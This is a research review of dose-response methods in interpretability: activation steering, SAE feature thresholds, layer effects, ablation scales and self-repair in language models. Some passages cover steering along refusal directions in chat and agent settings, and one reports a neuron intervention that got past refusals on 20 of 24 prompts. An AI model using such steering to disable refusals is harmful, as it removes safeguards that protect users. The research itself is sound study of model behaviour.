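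On the log-odds scale, both slopes are exactly 1, so each unit of dose shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both settings. But the slopes don't show that B needs a larger dose. The midpoint shows this but not the reason, because a lower baseline and a smaller effect per unit of dose can both raise it. Here only the baseline differs. A comparison of settings therefore needs the baseline and the slope as well as the midpoint.

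Tan and colleagues also used a ratio of slopes, which they called relative steerability. They derived one vector from each of two kinds of prompt, applied both vectors to the second kind, and divided the slopes. Because both slopes were measured in the same setting, the ratio is a better test of whether the vectors are interchangeable than of whether one vector works equally well in two settings.

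### Steering in chat and in a tool-using agent

Pinto tested the second question. He took a refusal direction from each model's activations in ordinary chat, then added the same vector at the same layer both in chat and when the model ran as an agent. The agent received the same task in the ReAct format, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. The tools were dummies that always returned the same results. Each comparison began with 200 prompts, and the model always produced its most probable token. The experiments included six models and had two arms, one that increased refusals and one that reduced them. The table shows results from the arm that increased refusals.

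The basic measure was whether the model refused, counting only replies that were still coherent. Pinto fitted a four-parameter curve for each setting and used 10,000 bootstrap samples to estimate the difference between the curves' midpoints.

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent ÷ chat | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 | 0.78 to 1.27 |
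| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | −945 to −806 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | −1.3 to 0.8 |

Llama needed a larger dose in the agent setting, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma needed smaller ones, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change. Gemma's midpoint fell by 886 units and Qwen2.5-7B's by 12, but each fell by about 38%. The percentages can be compared across models because dividing a model's two midpoints cancels its unit of dose.

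The ratio of effects behaved much as it does in the invented example. As the dose increased, it went from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama, whose midpoint rose, and from 10.05 to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B, whose midpoint fell. It crossed 1 in all five cases that Pinto could score, including two from the other arm. Averaging over doses didn't settle whether the agent weakened or strengthened steering either. For Llama, a ratio based on the area under each curve was 0.97, while the ratio at the highest dose was 1.11, and both intervals excluded 1, so the same replies supported opposite conclusions.

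Pinto also tested whether the curves differed in position or in height. He compared a model that adjusted the dose axis with an equally complex model that adjusted the size of the response. Adjusting the dose axis fitted better in all five cases, or in four when he dropped the highest doses. The fitted upper plateaus in chat and in the agent differed by no more than 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. They may be this close only because a refusal rate can't exceed 100% and both settings reached that limit.

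In Llama, the agent needed about 1.25 more units of dose to reach 10% of the rise, but only 0.78 more to reach 90%. The curve therefore did not simply shift sideways, and the midpoint difference of 1.01 summarizes a gap that narrows as the response rises.

Llama's midpoint coefficient was 21% higher in the agent than in chat, while the other models' midpoints were lower. Some simple explanations don't account for Llama's rise. Activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent, so a fixed coefficient gave a larger relative dose there, which should have lowered every midpoint. Measured in relative dose, Llama's midpoint rose by about 36%. Llama's activations also pointed less strongly away from the refusal direction in the agent than in chat. A calculation from the angles and lengths predicted that its midpoint would be about 40% lower in the agent.

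Besides the tools, the two settings also differed in their prompts, since only the chat prompt included an instruction that encouraged the model to comply. Removing such an instruction should make refusal easier, which could account for some of the lower midpoints but not for Llama's higher one. An earlier test on one model found no clear effect of this difference. Pinto planned an experiment that would edit the agent format while keeping the task fixed, but did not run it. The results therefore show that the midpoint differs between the two settings as a whole, but not which part of the agent format is responsible.

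Pinto described the readout as controlled for reply length, but a later audit found that it still correlated with length. If replies are longer in one setting, this correlation could shift one curve more than the other. He refitted the data with the same length correction in both settings, and no shift changed sign.

### A false shift from collapsed output

The largest increase in the data came from OLMo-2-7B, whose fitted midpoint rose from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 in the agent. But the fit captured a breakdown of the output rather than the response to steering, so the narrow interval for the difference (18.9 to 21.8) is not strong evidence that that response changed.

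In the agent, the effect on refusals reached 0.995 by dose 30 but fell to about zero at dose 43. Only 23% of replies were coherent at dose 30, and 1% at dose 43. The fitted curve sloped downward, and its midpoint lay where the effect on refusals was falling, between two doses that Pinto had tested. The effect first crossed the halfway level at a much lower dose, while it was still rising. Comparing these first crossings gave a difference of −3.6, so the fitted and observed shifts had opposite signs.

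The weighting made the fit worse. At dose 43, all 200 chat replies were incoherent, so that dose was dropped from the chat curve without any record. Two agent replies were coherent, which kept the dose in the agent curve, so the two curves covered different ranges of doses. The software could not estimate the noise in those two replies and assigned them the minimum value, which gave the least reliable point the most weight.

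The narrow interval did not reveal the error, because resampling the same prompts reproduced it. Pinto caught it with a screening rule that rejected any case whose midpoint lay beyond the dose at which the difference between chat and agent was no larger for the steering direction than for random directions. Across all eight combinations of model and arm, the fitted midpoints and observed crossings disagreed in sign in both rejected cases and in none of the six accepted ones. Pinto concluded that there was too much incoherent output to determine OLMo's shift from the data, so he did not treat −3.6 as a corrected estimate.

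### A failed prediction and a single upward shift

If someone could predict the shift before running the agent, they could adjust the dose in advance. Pinto tried to predict it from how sensitive each model's internal state was to the direction, measured before the model generated any text. This sensitivity ranked the shifts perfectly, first in four models and then in five. With four models, even a perfect ranking has a two-sided p-value of 0.083, because there are only 24 possible orders.

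Before testing Gemma-3-12B, Pinto recorded a prediction that its midpoint would rise, and by more than Llama's on a normalised scale. It fell by 38%, with an interval well away from zero, and he reported the prediction as refuted. The formula that had best fitted the earlier models predicted a change of +56 units, but the measured change was −886. For now, experimenters who want to know the midpoint in an agent have to measure it in that agent.

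Llama is the only model whose midpoint clearly rose, and the interval for its shift reaches zero when the fit leaves out the highest doses. In the other arm, the midpoint fell in both accepted cases. The evidence that the midpoint fell by more than a third in two models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the direction of the shift varies between models.

The design also makes upward shifts harder to find than downward ones, because an upward shift moves the agent's midpoint toward the doses at which output collapses, where the screening rule is more likely to reject it. Pinto calculated that the experiment had much less room to detect rises than falls, and Llama's result was already close to the upper limit. One rise among five accepted models is therefore not a usable estimate of how often the midpoint rises when a model switches from chat to acting as an agent.

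## Comparing features and layers

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many to fit a full curve to each. Even testing 300 features at eight doses on 100 prompts takes 240,000 replies. Experimenters can instead record each feature's threshold dose, the smallest tested dose that changes the behaviour by at least a fixed amount, such as 10 percentage points.

The threshold dose requires no curve fitting, but different curves can share the same value. The invented refusal directions from the first section all start from a refusal rate of 10%. At doses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the original direction first gains 10 points at dose 2. The three variants (steeper curve, higher midpoint and lower plateau) all reach that gain at dose 4, so the threshold dose can't distinguish one variant from another.

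It also doesn't show what happens at higher doses. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recommends sweeping each feature across a range of coefficients and checking coherence at each one. The experimenter then classifies the response as a steady change, a switch of mode in coherent text, or a breakdown.

If no tested dose produces the required change, the threshold dose is right-censored. The feature might need a higher dose than any tested, or it might have no usable range.

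### Features with close neighbours

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder's weights could predict how strongly an experimenter must push a feature to make a model refuse. They chose the 300 features whose activity rose most often on safety-related prompts compared with neutral text, then dropped any whose direction barely changed the model's output probabilities, leaving 75 to 300 features depending on the model and layer. They added each remaining feature's direction on 100 prompts, with coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. They set the threshold at a rise of 10 percentage points in the refusal rate.

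Their main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours in the autoencoder. The table shows its rank correlation with the threshold dose. A negative correlation means that features in crowded regions tended to need smaller doses.

| Model and layer | Depth | Censored | Mean threshold without censored features | Correlation without censored features | Correlation with them |
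|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12 of 100 | 3.39 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27 of 100 | 3.84 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 2 of 75 | 4.25 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46 of 100 | 4.83 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 0 of 300 | 6.11 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 0 of 300 | 6.71 | −0.220 | −0.220 |

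The pattern also appeared with an autoencoder four times as large at layer 20 of the 2B model. However, neighbour density and the other predictors could only roughly rank features. In the first three conditions in the table, a formula fitted to some features explained at most 7% of the variation in log threshold dose among the others. An experimenter could use the geometry to decide which features to try first, but would still need a sweep to find the dose.

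Khan and colleagues suggest that a push along one feature also moves the activation along its neighbours, so a smaller push is enough when those neighbours also promote refusal. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding the first with a coefficient of 5 moves the activation by 2 along the second. In the 9B model at layer 20, the neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine similarity of 0.129 with a refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for those of hard-to-steer features. This evidence is weakened by the researchers' definition of the refusal direction as the average of the selected features, because features in a crowded region would tend to lie near that average even if their neighbours had no effect.

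One simple geometric measure, the separation between activations for positive and negative examples, did not predict how well steering worked. Bas and Novak expected steering to work better when the separation was larger, but across 50 behaviours its correlation with the average trait score was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### What dropping censored features hides

Leaving out censored features removes the ones that were hardest to steer. In Gemma-2-9B, the mean threshold without them was only 14% higher at layer 36 than at layer 20. If each censored feature counts as 20, the highest coefficient tested, the means become 11.8 at layer 36 and 4.7 at layer 20, a ratio of about 2.5. The true ratio is unknown, since some features might need much more than 20. A median is safer because it doesn't depend on the exact values of the censored features, as long as they make up less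 than half of all features.

Dropping censored features can also change the apparent relationship between geometry and dose. At layer 22 of the 2B model, it strengthens the correlation from −0.222 to −0.512. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation was about +0.28 across all 113 features, the opposite sign to the other models, because the 15 censored features tended to have close neighbours. The correlation was about zero among the other 98, so analysing only those would leave out the evidence that features with close neighbours were more likely to fail in this model.

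The number of censored features depends on the threshold as well as the model. With the larger autoencoder, 3% of features were censored when the threshold was a 5-point rise and 30% when it was a 20-point rise. The correlations were similar at both thresholds.

### The coarse grid and the keyword classifier

At layer 20 of the 2B model, 87 of the 88 uncensored features had a threshold dose of 2, 3 or 5. When the recorded threshold is 5, the true threshold could be anywhere above 3 and up to 5, so the data show little about how much features differ. This may be one reason why the geometry predicted the order of the thresholds better than their size. If the other layers were similar, more doses between 1 and 10 would have helped more than the three at or below 1.

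The measure of refusal was also crude, counting any reply that contained a phrase such as "I cannot". Among 160 replies, it detected only 57.5% of the refusals identified by an independent judge, although almost all the replies it counted were refusals. If that detection rate were constant, a measured rise of 10 points would require a true rise of about 17, and the recorded threshold doses would be too high.

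The error rate was probably not constant, because agreement with the judge fell to 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20. Khan and colleagues argue that the missed refusals make their correlations conservative. That holds if the errors are unrelated to geometry. But some features may promote the listed phrases while others produce more polite refusals, so the correlation could partly reflect a feature's effect on wording.

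Keyword rules can perform much worse than this. In *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, Zhao (2026) retracted two conclusions after such rules agreed poorly with a judge model. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.09, compared with 0.56 for the counts that Khan and colleagues published.

They did not measure off-target effects. If crowded features work partly by moving their neighbours, those with the lowest threshold doses could also have the most side effects, so choosing features for potency might be a mistake.

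### Why depth changes the response

In the deepest layers that Khan and colleagues tested, steering either failed for many features or made the replies incoherent. At layer 36 of the 9B model, 46% of features were censored. At layer 24 of the 2B model, incoherent replies disrupted the response curves so badly that the researchers excluded the layer from their main analysis.

They attribute the collapse at layer 24 to longer activations, which had a length of about 188 there and 75 at layer 22. They think the same coefficients therefore applied about 2.5 times as much force. But under their formula, the added vector has the same length at both layers, so it should turn the longer activation less. If the experiment instead scaled the vector with the activation, the relative dose would have been the same at both layers. Neither version explains the collapse, but longer activations could help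 explain why so many features at layer 36 never reached the threshold.

Activation norms generally grow with depth because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. In *Angular Steering* (2025), Vu and Nguyen found roughly exponential growth in every model they tested. The same raw coefficient is therefore a smaller relative dose in later layers. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that instructing a model to show a trait also changes its activations by a larger absolute amount in later layers.

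In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for switching the language of a model's answers, a vector of length 1 was enough in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, while length 5 worked best around layer 20. Strong additions in early layers badly damaged coherence, but equally strong additions in late layers did not. The researchers suggest that later layers hold language information in a more separable form. Activations that grow with depth would produce the same pattern, so testing this explanation would require comparing layers at equal relative doses.

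A layer search at one raw coefficient has a similar problem. Raj first compared all layers at coefficients of −1 and 1, then tested nine doses from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around the best one. The second step reduces the risk of choosing a layer only because a coefficient of 1 happened to suit it. The search could still miss a layer far from the best one that responds well only at 2. Raj reported relative doses alongside the coefficients, which at least shows readers how strong the chosen interventions were.

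Even at equal relative doses, depth matters because later layers have to turn the added vector into a change in behaviour. Liu found that the cosine needed to change behaviour was lowest near the middle of the network, at about 0.4, and rose towards both ends. One early neuron needed 0.67. For a vector at right angles to the activation, these cosines correspond to relative doses of 0.44 and 0.90. Activation length can't explain this U-shape because the cosine already accounts for it. Near the end, too few layers may remain to carry the effect, but that can't explain the rise near the beginning, where nearly all the layers remain.

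The best layer also depends on the task. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, measured how much intervening in each layer changed the model's internal representations. The most sensitive layers were early and middle ones for two sets of general instructions, but were at the beginning and end of the network for mathematics problems with a required output format.

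### Spreading a dose over several layers

An experimenter can also vary the strength of an intervention by changing how many layers receive it. Kang and Kim did this while making models pay more attention to instructions. Each token has a key vector that affects how much other tokens draw on it, and they multiplied the keys of the instruction tokens by a scaling factor. The first increases in the factor produced almost all of the change in the representations, and further increases added little. Applying the scaling to more layers, starting with the most sensitive, increased the change smoothly.

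They used this in a method that starts by steering every layer. If the steered model's most likely next token has too low a probability in the unsteered model, the method halves the number of steered layers and tries again. Average accuracy across their benchmarks rose from 70.0% to 76.5%.

The smooth curve is evidence about changes in representations, not behaviour. It may also be specific to attention, whose weights must sum to 1. Once instruction tokens receive nearly all of the weight, increasing the factor further changes little. Adding a vector to the residual stream has no such limit, although normalisation eventually flattens its effect.

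*PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared adding vectors at 12 layers with adding a vector at one. The researchers steered a tutoring model toward seven teaching moves, such as giving a hint or asking a student to explain a step. They matched the total length of the added vectors, and steering 12 layers produced the intended move more often in all seven cases. However, this matching gave the single layer a much larger dose than any of the 12 received. The comparison supports spreading that total dose across layers, but steering one layer might have worked better at a smaller dose.

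Removing the four earliest layers reduced success on six of the seven moves, while removing the four latest reduced it on none. Fewer than twelve additions may therefore have been enough.

More layers can also make steering worse. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derived vectors from small trained changes to a model's weights and used them to control features of its writing, such as bullet points and analogies. Steering at all layers instead of one raised average success from 64.7% to 81.2% in a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% in a Gemma model, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in a Mistral model. The one-layer and all-layer versions used different trained weight changes, so the number of layers was not the only difference between them.

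Counting the steered layers can misrepresent how widely a dose is spread. Kunda and colleagues therefore calculated an effective layer count:

P = 1 / Σ p²

Here p is each layer's share of the total squared vector length, and the sum runs over the layers. Ten equal vectors give a count of 10. If one layer holds 90% of the total and nine others share the rest equally, the count is only about 1.2. The average count was 7.4 for Qwen, 11.1 for Mistral and 20.3 for Gemma. Qwen gained most from all-layer steering despite having the lowest count, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

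### Why the slope at dose zero can mislead

A much faster way to compare components is to calculate a gradient, which gives the slope of the response at dose zero. One backward pass through the model gives the slope for every component at once. But the response to a larger dose t also depends on how the slope changes:

change in output ≈ s·t + ½·k·t²

where s is the slope at zero and k is the curvature. Suppose one component has a slope of 1 and no curvature, while another has no slope and a curvature of 0.5. At dose 1 their effects are 1 and 0.25, but at dose 10 they are 10 and 25. A ranking by slope would put the second component last, even though it has the larger effect at any dose above 4.

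Liu's arithmetic neuron, which makes Llama-3.1-8B multiply instead of add, behaves like the second component. Among 61 neurons, it ranked last by gradient and first by curvature. According to Liu, its vector's direction has little immediate effect on the output, but later layers amplify it. A gradient for the next token also poorly predicts a switch that comes several tokens later.

Gradient scores are also higher for neurons that add long vectors, because the score measures the effect per unit of the neuron's own activity. Doubling the vector's length doubles the score, but it also halves the activity needed to make the output collapse. Liu compared gradient ranking with a filter designed to find neurons that control refusal in Qwen2.5-3B. Intervening on the best neuron in the gradient's top 20 got past refusals on 6 of 24 prompts, compared with 20 of 24 for the best of the 19 neurons the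 filter selected. The filter also found all four neurons already known to control refusal, none of which were in the gradient's top 20.

Curvature helps explain why the gradient missed the arithmetic neuron, but ranking by curvature is not a reliable way to find others. When Liu scanned 200 neurons, some with high curvature in Qwen had no effect when dosed alone. Curvature also describes only the region around dose zero, and ranking by it favours long vectors more strongly than ranking by gradient does, since doubling a vector's length quadruples the curvature.

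Liu limits the criticism to next-token gradients at dose zero, which can work well for smaller interventions. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested these gradients on autoencoder features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The gradient closely predicted how small additions affected the probability of a given answer. When the researchers set a single feature to zero and the answer's probability changed, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on how feature activity and answers varied together were correct in 17% to 35% of cases.

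These results are compatible with Liu's, because Guo and colleagues studied immediate answers and mostly modest changes, while the arithmetic neuron takes effect only with a large dose and over several tokens. The response to a small real dose has the same weakness as a gradient. With the larger autoencoder that Khan and colleagues tested, the change in refusals at a coefficient of 1 had a rank correlation of −0.339 with the threshold dose. Neighbour density, which can be calculated without steering, had a stronger correlation of −0.435.

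## Ablation as a dose

The strength of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's activation. Researchers have several conventions for choosing that value, each suited to a different question.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | Its average over a chosen set of inputs | What happens if it carries only what those inputs have in common? |
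| Resample | Its value on another input, drawn at random | What happens if it carries information about the wrong input? |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input that differs in one relevant detail | How much does the output depend on that detail? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the model do without the component's information about the input? |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every input is a sentence about two people in a shop, the mean keeps whatever the component contributes to ordinary grammar. A mean over general web text would keep different information, so "mean ablation" is an incomplete description unless the experimenter names the inputs.

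Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on a false one. Replacing 6 with 2 deletes the evidence that the statement is true, but it also gives later layers evidence that the statement is false. They call the second effect spoofing and designed optimal ablation to minimize it. The method starts with the component's average value as the replacement and adjusts it by gradient descent until the loss stops falling. No replacement that ignores the input can do better than the best constant, because the expected loss of a random replacement is the average loss of the constants it draws from.

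They compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation. So on this task, most of the damage that the usual methods attribute to losing a component comes from the replacement value. But optimal ablation can make a component look less important than it is. If 90% of the correct answers were "yes", the best constant might reduce the loss simply by pushing the model toward "yes".

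### A scale for replacement values

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put replacement values on a common scale. Their scale requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the property of interest, such as a true statement and a false one with the same wording except for one fact. If the activation is a(x) on one input and a(x′) on its partner, the midpoint m and the contrast Δ are

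m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

and a replacement value v has the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = +1 the activation is unchanged. At 0 it is at the midpoint, so the contrast between the two inputs is gone. At −1 it has the partner's value, which inverts the contrast. Readers who prefer a dose that starts at zero can use (1 − λ)/2, which is 0 for the untouched model and 1 for a full swap.

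For the neuron with activations 6 and 2, m is 4 and Δ is −4. Zero ablation on the true statement has a dose of 2 × (4 − 0)/(−4) = −2, so it goes well past a full swap. If three-quarters of the inputs used for the average are true statements, the average is 5 and mean ablation has a dose of +0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
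|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 (the average) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 (the midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

The last column shows that zero ablation doubles the signal on the false statement instead of removing it. Setting the neuron to zero on both statements stops it from distinguishing them, but a value of zero looks like strong evidence of falsity.

Dividing by the contrast can also give the same constant very different doses on different pairs. If another pair has activations of 4.2 and 3.8, the average of 5 has a dose of +5 on the first of them. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1. They examined two attention heads in GPT-2 small. The dose of mean ablation fell outside −1 to +1 on 8% of pairs for one head and 40% for the other, although the median dose was close to 0 for both.

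The dose from resampling is even less predictable. When half of the possible donor inputs are true and half are false, the dose averages 0 but is usually near +1 or −1 in a single run.

### When other components seem to compensate

The dose matters for interpreting self-repair, in which the rest of the model appears to make up for an ablated component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each layer directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's preferred token.

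In some cases, a later attention layer raised that logit more than before. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found similar "backup" heads and suggested dropout as the cause, since dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

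McGrath and colleagues also described two simple circuits that a single ablation can't distinguish. In one, a later component always cancels an earlier one, so removing the earlier one leaves the output unchanged. In the other, the later component is a backup that does nothing until the earlier one is removed, then takes over its function.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. It defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair appeared in several model families, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

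They identified two causes, the first of which is the final normalisation. Removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. They estimated that this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough guide. The effect also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, zero ablation caused this amplification every time and resampling caused it about 91% of the time.

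The second cause is a small number of neurons that partly cancel the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For another head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

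### A response that was there all along

Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, essentially a general form of the second cause. In their account, later parts of the model respond in proportion to the signal from an earlier component, whether or not anyone ablates that component. Some of these parts oppose the signal, so when it weakens, their opposition weakens too, which looks like repair.

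They tested the idea by having Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B label factual statements true or false. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then varied the dose to these core neurons and measured later neurons, along with similar parts that write along one fixed direction.

This takes a nested intervention. With the invented activations of 6 and 2, a dose of +0.5 sets the core to 5 on the true statement. The experimenter records the margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. Next, the experimenter runs the false statement with its core set to the mirror-image value of 3 and saves the activation of a later neuron. Finally, the experimenter repeats the first run with the saved activation inserted. The drop in the margin is the later neuron's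 contribution E at that dose. The core has the same dose in both runs on the true statement, so the direct effect of dosing it largely cancels out.

If the later neuron responds in proportion to the core's signal, its contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here γ is the slope, and "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core. A neuron with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. For one neuron in layer 27 of Qwen, own is −1.79 and γ is −1.16, so its contribution is −2.95 logits in the untouched model, −1.79 at dose 0 and −0.63 at dose −1. It pushes against the correct answer in all three cases, but less strongly as the dose falls. Someone who compared only the untouched model with an ablation at dose 0 would see the contribution rise by 1.16 and might conclude that the neuron was compensating for the ablation.

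The researchers fitted lines to 81 directions that the cores could influence, using doses of +1, 0 and −1. They counted 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) as following the law. Their criterion was only that the slope differed reliably from zero, which can also be true of a curved response, so the count is not strong evidence for a straight line.

Better evidence comes from doses of +0.5 and −0.5, which were run after the lines were fixed. At these doses, the lines explained 91% of the variance in contributions in Llama, 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral. The median error was about 9% of a direction's range. The Mistral result depends on giving true and false statements separate values of "own", since with a shared value the predictions were worse than guessing the average. If a backup had switched on only when the signal was nearly gone, the contributions at these doses would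 have fallen off the line.

The responses are not perfectly straight. A quadratic curve fitted to the same three doses had about a sixth of the line's squared error at the new doses. Ahmad and colleagues call the curvature small, partly because adding a quadratic term barely changed the slopes. But a quadratic term of any size has little effect on the slope when doses are evenly spaced on both sides of 0. The 9% error is a better reason to treat the line as a useful approximation.

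The mirror-image doses can also hide curvature. If a later neuron's activation depended on the square of the core's distance from the midpoint, and the statements were otherwise equivalent, the neuron would have the same activation on both statements. Swapping the activations would change nothing, so the measured contribution would be zero. E can therefore follow a straight line even if the neuron's activation follows a curve.

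The researchers could also partly predict the size of a slope from the model's weights, by checking how closely the core's output vector matched the vectors that a later part reads. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model. This is some evidence that the two are connected before any intervention. But the measure predicted a part's contribution in the untouched model about equally well, so it isn't specific evidence about slopes.

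Beyond −1 the responses flattened, and the lines overestimated the changes. Only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their line beyond that point. The law is therefore limited in how far it can explain earlier ablation results, because zero ablation often means a dose outside the tested range, as in the invented example, where the dose is −2.

### One cause or several

Ahmad and colleagues also tried the method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had chosen the model, task and list of components. Of ten later heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier researchers had labelled five of the seven as backups. Two of the other three heads showed no clear response. The last had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the experimenters dosed the two core heads together with a third head that carried much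 of the signal to it.

The IOI result weakens the case for backups that switch on, but a negative slope alone isn't evidence against them. Any component that compensates for a lost signal will have a negative slope, because it contributes more as the signal disappears. A backup's contribution can even rise steadily from zero in the untouched model. Intermediate doses help distinguish the accounts because they show whether the contribution changes steadily or suddenly.

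The evidence on normalisation gives less support to a single cause. In the three models the researchers checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the most prominent counterweights. But their dosed swap replaces the original signal with an opposing one, so it does not necessarily shorten the residual stream as a deletion does. They acknowledge that the check does not carry over to deletions, so it does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%.

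Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, zeroed ten GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve the right name in the IOI task. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the lost margin. Heads that normally suppress the answer accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers accounted for 0.51. That leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

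The 0.32 logits fit a standing opposition well. The 0.51 might too, but Gupta and colleagues varied the number of ablated heads instead of ablating the same heads by graded amounts, so the result doesn't show whether those parts responded in proportion to the dose.

Their comparison of model sizes further supports the idea. When they removed heads worth 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12. Before any ablation, the suppressing heads had lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits in the smaller model but by only 0.2 in the larger one. A model with less suppression to release should show less repair, as the larger model did. Other parts also compensated less in the larger models, so the difference in suppression explains only some of the decline in repair.

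Some backups might be truly dormant. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, another 2026 study, shows mathematically that measuring components one at a time in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. It therefore ranks components by how much more their removal matters once the main ones are gone. Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out components that have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation, but they say that such a component would contradict their account.

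Proportional release probably explains much of the compensation within the natural range, but the evidence is too narrow to establish a single cause. The main experiments use one-word answers to true-or-false questions, and only pairs that the model had answered correctly. The researchers selected the later directions because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so 68 out of 81 is not an estimate for components in general. The scale also needs a natural partner for each input, which is easy to write for a factual statement (a false version) but not obvious for a request for a poem.

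### Do circuit findings survive a change of method?

A circuit is a small set of components and connections meant to explain a behaviour. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour remains. Miller and colleagues identified six choices that define such a test, including the replacement value, which tokens to ablate, and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices, and that scores changed a lot with the method. A forum post about the paper reports that two published circuits, for IOI and for completing Python function documentation, were much less faithful to the full model under a more precise test.

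A circuit can pass a test that uses one ablation method and fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found its circuits using counterfactual ablation. Under mean ablation, Python documentation circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one for Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Circuits that held up under other methods generally kept most of the model's connections, so there were fewer left to replace.

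Small differences between circuits also depend on the type of ablation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the group of inputs from which the researchers had extracted them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation, but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. Zeroing connections instead of components had a much larger effect. In models with at least 410 million parameters, accuracy was between 35% and 90% when the researchers zeroed the outputs of whole components, and at most 0.5% when they zeroed individual connections.

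Broader conclusions have held up better across ablation methods. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zero-ablated circuits for six tasks in five models. They found that removing another task's circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. Their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

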